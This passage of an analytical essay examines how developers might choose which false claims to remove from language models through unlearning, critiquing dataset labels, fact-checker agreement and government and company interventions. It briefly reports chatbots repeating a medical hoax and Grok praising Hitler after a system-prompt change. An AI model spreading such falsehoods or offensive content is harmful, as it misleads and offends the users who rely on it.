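SciUnlearn draws its claims from retracted papers, so it relies on a real institution's verdict. Paul and colleagues found 91 retracted papers through the Retraction Watch database and used GPT-5 to extract 141 claims from them. Other language models then scored the claims for accuracy, independence and clarity, and experts scored a sample. "Accuracy" here means that a claim matches the paper, and the process included no check of whether the claim was false.

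Journals also retract papers for plagiarism, duplicate publication or missing ethical approval. *Cureus* retracted the article that mentioned bixonimania because of three irrelevant references, which are no reason to doubt its findings about 250 patients. A forget set of all the article's claims would include those findings.

The computer science and medical papers in SciUnlearn were not chosen for being retracted, so many of their claims are presumably true. One such claim is that training a model on English job titles makes it better at ranking job skills in English and worse in other languages. For these claims, the label means only "remove this". Such labels are enough to test whether unlearning works, but they don't show how to choose what to unlearn. The dataset cost about $37 in calls to GPT-5, but finding out which claims from the retracted papers are false could mean repeating the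 studies.

Fore and colleagues' climate experiment comes closest to real misinformation, and its labels are the most doubtful. They combined two datasets. The first, *CLIMATE-FEVER* (Diggelmann et al., 2020), has 1,535 climate claims from the internet. For each claim, a program retrieved five sentences from Wikipedia, and annotators marked whether each sentence supported the claim, refuted it or did neither.

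| Label in Climate-FEVER | Claims | Treatment in the unlearning study |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 655 | True |
| Refuted | 253 | False |
| Not enough information | 474 | Dropped |
| Disputed (evidence on both sides) | 153 | Not mentioned |

A claim counted as refuted if at least one of the five sentences refuted it and none supported it. The annotators often disagreed, with an agreement of 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Diggelmann and colleagues wrote that it is impossible to assign a final verdict to a claim, and that their claim labels served only to measure how well a program could predict them. Fore and colleagues treated these labels as the truth. They also dropped the claims with too little evidence, which made up almost a third of the dataset and included many of the claims a developer would find hardest to judge.

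The second dataset labels statements by their stance on climate change, not by whether they are true. For *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020) extracted 2,050 statements of opinion that news articles attributed to someone, such as "climate change requires immediate action" in a sentence that begins "Scientists believe that." Eight online workers judged whether each statement agreed with the view that climate change is a serious concern, disagreed with it or was neutral.

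Fore and colleagues labelled a statement true if every worker chose "agree" or "neutral", and false if every worker chose "disagree" or "neutral". A statement that all eight called neutral satisfies both rules, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to it. If some workers chose "agree" and others "disagree", the researchers used GPT-4-Turbo to label the statement, but its label also measured agreement with the view, not truth. The researchers dropped any statement that GPT-4-Turbo labelled neutral or unclear.

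Concern about climate change and accuracy about it are different things, as these invented examples show:

| | Suggests that climate change is serious | Suggests that it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| True | Sea levels have risen since 1880. | The climate also changed before humans existed. |
| False | Sea levels will rise six metres by 2030. | Global warming is a hoax. |

The rule would label the whole left column true and the whole right column false, so it would get two of the four wrong. Unlearning would then make a true statement about past climates less likely, and fine-tuning on the "true" claims would teach the model an exaggeration. One real statement in the dataset was that global warming "would open stretches of the Arctic Ocean to shipping and drilling". Workers gave it all three labels, since an oil company might welcome this and an environmentalist might fear it, but whether the statement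 is true doesn't depend on who says it.

Nobody has counted how many of the climate labels are wrong. Most may well be right, because news articles that dismiss climate change often make false claims. But the experiment's scores for matching and contradicting the truth partly measure whether a model's answers express concern about climate change.

GPT-4-Turbo also wrote the questions and graded the answers. For the claim that the climate crisis was manufactured to create a "climate-industrial complex", it wrote a question that already called the idea a conspiracy theory. The researchers replaced such questions by hand when they noticed them. If GPT-4-Turbo was wrong about a claim, it could repeat the mistake in the label, the question and the grade.

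### How often fact-checkers agree

A developer working with real web text could use the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. Several studies have compared organisations that checked the same claims:

| Study | Material | Claims in common | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim | PolitiFact (1,178 checks) and *The Washington Post* (325), 2013–2016 | 77 | 49 (64%) |
| Lee and colleagues | Snopes (11,639) and PolitiFact (10,710), 2016–2022 | 749 | 521 identical ratings (70%) |
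| Lelo | Five Brazilian organisations (600), 2022 | 142 | 97 (68%) |
| Markowitz and colleagues | 513 statements by Donald Trump that PolitiFact rated half true or worse | 77% also in the *Post*'s list | Correlation of 0.45 between severity ratings |

The figures for Brazil come from a review in Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025), in *FACTors*.

Some agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

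$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed rate of agreement and *p_e* is the rate expected by chance. An early draft of Lim's study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gave a kappa of 0.52, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. In the draft, Lim called this much too low for social science. The published version, *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018), adds that the organisations agreed fairly well on outright truths and falsehoods but much less on ratings such as "Half True".

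*“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion. It found only one real contradiction among the 228 cases in which Snopes and PolitiFact gave different ratings. In 98 cases the organisations used different scales, in 57 they checked slightly different claims, and in 59 they focused on different parts of the same story. For example, Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay raise "False", while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because their office budgets had gone up. Most of the remaining differences came from timing.

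Fact-checkers seldom contradict each other, but they often disagree about how misleading a statement is. A developer who copies their ratings automatically would run into these disagreements about degree. Even after Lee and colleagues merged "false" with "mostly false" and "true" with "mostly true", 26% of the matched claims got different verdicts. Some of these pairs were probably not the same claim, since the matching program was right about 75% of the time when it declared a match, according to their *Matching claims appendix* (2023).

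*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in Trump's statements. *The Washington Post* and PolitiFact agreed almost perfectly on statements that PolitiFact rated "pants on fire", but the *Post*'s ratings of statements that PolitiFact rated half true looked random. For example, the *Post* gave its worst rating to Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection, while PolitiFact rated it half true because he had once received an award for donating land.

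Markowitz and colleagues conclude that fact-checkers almost always agree on whether a statement is basically true or false. But the *Post*'s database contained only statements it had judged false or misleading, so most of the comparison couldn't show whether the fact-checkers disagreed about that. The researchers also searched the database for the 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true, and found one. They searched only for the exact words, so they could have missed others.

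### Why easy claims raise agreement

High agreement on a sample says little about a forget set that contains harder claims. Suppose fact-checkers agree on 95% of clear claims and 55% of borderline ones. If *c* is the share of clear claims, overall agreement is

$$0.95\,c + 0.55\,(1-c)$$

This gives 91% when nine tenths of the claims are clear, but 75% when half are. Altuncu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that most fact-checking datasets contain mainly claims that the evidence clearly supports or refutes.

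One fact-checking dataset covers almost every active English-language organisation that has signed one of two international codes of practice. A program found that only 2,977 of its 113,762 distinct claims, or 2.6%, had been checked by more than one organisation. A developer who required verdicts from two organisations before adding a claim to the forget set would therefore lose nearly all the candidates. The remaining claims would mostly be famous ones, which are also the hardest to remove.

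Fact-checkers also choose which claims to check. Snopes found the claim true or mostly true in about 29% of its articles, compared with 11% for PolitiFact. Their archives are therefore a better source for a forget set than for a retain set, which needs many true statements close to the false ones.

The choice of claims can have a political slant even when every verdict is right. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023), which draws on 35,014 checks by PolitiFact and Snopes, reports asymmetries in the false statements about politicians that the two sites pick up. If a developer removed only the falsehoods these sites had checked, the model could keep more falsehoods about one party's politicians than the other's. The study also counts Snopes's "mixture" rating as false. That may be acceptable in a statistical analysis, but a forget set built this way would include partly true claims.

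The supply of verdicts is also shrinking. Duke Reporters’ Lab (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects in June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. *The Washington Post*, whose ratings two of the studies above relied on, has dropped its Fact Checker column.

### Scientists, crowds and language models

Scientists know their subject better than journalists do, but they rarely publish verdicts on single sentences. One exception is Climate Feedback, a website where scientists review claims in the news. *Automatic Claim Review for Climate Science via Explanation Generation* (2021) reports that scientists use the site almost exclusively to refute incorrect claims, so it has the same shortage of true statements. Larger bodies such as the World Health Organization mostly give advice, which may reflect practical needs as well as evidence, as the advice on masks did in 2020.

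Crowds can check far more claims. On the social network X, volunteers called Community Notes contributors label posts as misleading or not. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) compared them with users who replied to posts with links to professional fact-checks. The two groups' majority verdicts agreed on 80.2% of the posts both had assessed, and agreement was much higher for posts considered misleading than for the rest. The disagreements matter because a forget set should exclude true claims that someone has wrongly called misleading.

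In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), crowdworkers rated articles from 1 (not misleading at all) to 7 (false or extremely misleading). Workers who searched for evidence, or read evidence that others had found, agreed on the extreme ratings more often and showed less partisan bias. A developer who uses a crowd to choose the forget set should therefore pay workers to investigate, although this is slower and more expensive.

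Language models are the only judges that could assess millions of claims. In 2020, the program that Diggelmann and colleagues tested got only 39% of the Climate-FEVER labels right, but current models are much better at this kind of task, so old results like this are a poor guide to their accuracy. The more lasting problem is that a model used as a judge may itself accept the false claim, as several chatbots did with bixonimania.

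Combining judges helps less than it seems to. If two judges each wrongly reject 5% of true claims, and their mistakes are independent, both will reject the same true claim 0.25% of the time. But if half of each judge's mistakes come from a source they both trust, this will happen at least 2.5% of the time, or ten times as often. In early 2020, a fact-checker, a crowd and a language model could all have relied on the same official advice about masks.

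### Two proposals about truth

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of questions that many people get wrong, counts a statement as true only if it is literally true of the real world. A statement that is true only within a tradition, such as astrology, counts as false. The paper compares this standard to the one that scientific articles and Wikipedia use. An answer is truthful if it avoids stating anything false, so "I don't know" counts as truthful.

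This is a sensible standard, but people still have to apply it. When outside researchers reviewed samples of the questions, their answers suggested that they disagreed with about 6–7% of the benchmark's reference answers, though Lin and colleagues suspected that some of these disagreements were the reviewers' mistakes. The CURaTE experiment included all 817 questions in its forget set. At that rate, about 50 to 57 of them would have a disputed answer, even though the benchmark was built from common misconceptions.

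*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. Institutions would test systems before release and rule on disputed statements afterwards. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship and propaganda.

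The proposal to rule on negligent falsehoods has one safeguard that a forget set lacks. Each ruling concerns something a system actually said, so anyone can quote the statement and argue about it. If a captured institution compiled a forget set, the public would see only that the model no longer mentioned certain claims.

*The Problem of Disinformation* (2024) criticizes research that tries to fight disinformation without first establishing that the claims are false. It argues that suppressing true statements risks doing more harm than good to democracy, and that when people distrust an institution, the institution may be to blame. A developer who removed every claim that undermines trust in health authorities would also remove accurate reports of the authorities' mistakes.

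### What governments and companies have tried

Governments and companies already influence what models treat as true, though mostly without unlearning algorithms. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells US agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Under the order, models should acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, which would suit many contested claims. But the order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma, so it takes a side in a dispute about values while asking developers to be neutral.

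In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance for applying the order and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Companies have to supply documents about their models and a way for users to report answers that break the principles, but they do not have to hand over their weights. The order covers government purchases, and a company can comply by retraining a model or changing the instructions it gives the model.

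China's rules go further, affecting a model's training data and weights as well as its output. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. They require content to uphold "core socialist values" and ban false and harmful information. A company that finds illegal content in its model's output must stop generating that content and correct the problem through measures such as further training. Under more detailed requirements from 2024, developers should not use a data source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful. They should also have a list of at least 10,000 keywords and test which questions the model refuses. The rules treat falsehood and political opposition as one problem, which is the kind of capture that Evans and colleagues feared.

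In February 2025 the American company Perplexity tried to reverse some of the effects of Chinese censorship on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Perplexity had experts identify about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts about them, and trained the model to answer. The retrained model, R1 1776, had its weights changed by fine-tuning on good answers instead of unlearning bad ones. Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, later found that a compressed version of a smaller R1 1776 model again gave refusals in line with Chinese censorship, much as unlearned content can return after quantization.

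In June 2025, Elon Musk said that his company xAI would use its model Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then train a new model on the result. This would change the model's weights by changing its training data. It would also mean that one model's output determined nearly everything its successor was trained on. If Grok deleted a true claim, the new training data would contain less evidence of the mistake. Musk did not explain in the announcement how Grok would determine what counted as an error, or how anyone could object.

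xAI has also changed Grok's answers without retraining it. In July 2025 its system prompt told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the line after Grok praised Hitler. Outsiders could follow both changes because the company publishes its prompts. However, xAI later blamed outdated instructions elsewhere in its code, so the published prompt had not told the whole story.

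Other developers publish general rules. In the 2025 versions of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI tells models to take an objective point of view and to describe significant positions on disputed topics fairly, without giving false balance to poorly supported ones. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to give balanced information where informed people disagree because of values or ambiguous evidence, and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. This rule is close to the epistemic criterion that Hand defends for schools. Neither document lists the claims that count as settled, so each company's staff and models have to decide case by case.

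| Measure | What it changes | What the public can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| US order | Purchasing rules; the company chooses the method | The order, the instructions and some company documents |
| Chinese rules | Training data, weights and output | The rules |
| R1 1776 | Weights | The weights, and a summary of the method |
| Musk's corpus plan | Training data, and through it the weights | An announcement |
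| Grok's system prompt | Output only | The published part of the prompt |
| Developers' rules | Mostly weights, through fine-tuning | The rules |

### Seeing and correcting a mistake

All these judges will sometimes be wrong, so it matters what happens to their mistakes. A visible label leaves the claim in place and adds a verdict. For example, a chatbot's answer could describe the claim, state that it is false and link to the evidence. A user who disagrees can then check the evidence and report any error.

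Users can't easily tell when a claim has been unlearned. Suppose that in February 2021 a developer had removed the claim that the COVID virus was man-made. Someone who asked about the virus's origin would have got an answer that left out this possibility, with no sign of the removal. The answer would have looked the same if the model had never learned the claim or had given it little weight. Facebook's ban on the claim was public, so critics could attack it, and the company withdrew it after three and a half months.

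The feedback channels that the US instructions require don't solve this problem. People can report an answer that seems wrong or biased, but few will report that something they have never heard of is missing.

Developers could make removal more visible by publishing a register of the claims they remove. Each entry would state the claim, the date, the evidence against it, who judged it and which questions the developer used to check the result. Such a list would do little harm because most false claims are already public, whereas publishing a list of bomb-making instructions would defeat the purpose of removing them. Outsiders could put the same questions to the model and check whether it had also lost related knowledge. They could do this much more thoroughly if the developer released the weights from before and after unlearning, but anyone could then use the old model.

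A mistaken removal is also harder to correct than a mistaken label, which the developer can delete. Further training may bring back the unlearned claim but not the true knowledge lost with it, and returning to an older copy of the model would also undo every other removal made since.

### The case for removing claims anyway

Labels work only when somebody reads them. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on false baking advice, and it wrote code that set an oven to 450°F. Such code has no natural place for a warning, and its user may never ask what temperature bakers recommend. As models do more work as agents, such as booking appointments or writing software, more of their false beliefs will affect people who never see those beliefs stated.

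Labels are also easy to remove from a model anyone can download. Someone who runs it without the developer's system prompt, filter or search tool gets whatever is in the weights. Changing the weights isn't guaranteed to work either, but it protects people who use the model in good faith through someone else's product.

The objection about visibility also applies to leaving a claim in place. A patient who heard about bixonimania from a chatbot in 2024 couldn't see that the diagnosis came from a hoax, and had no reason to contest it. Developers also make choices that users can't see whenever they filter training data, and a public register of unlearned claims would be more open than that filtering.

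These arguments are strongest for specific, harmful falsehoods that no informed person defends. Bixonimania is a very clear case, because the researcher who invented it has explained how and why she did it. For claims about the origin of COVID, however, a developer would have to pick a judge whom many informed people distrust, and users could not easily discover if the judge was wrong.
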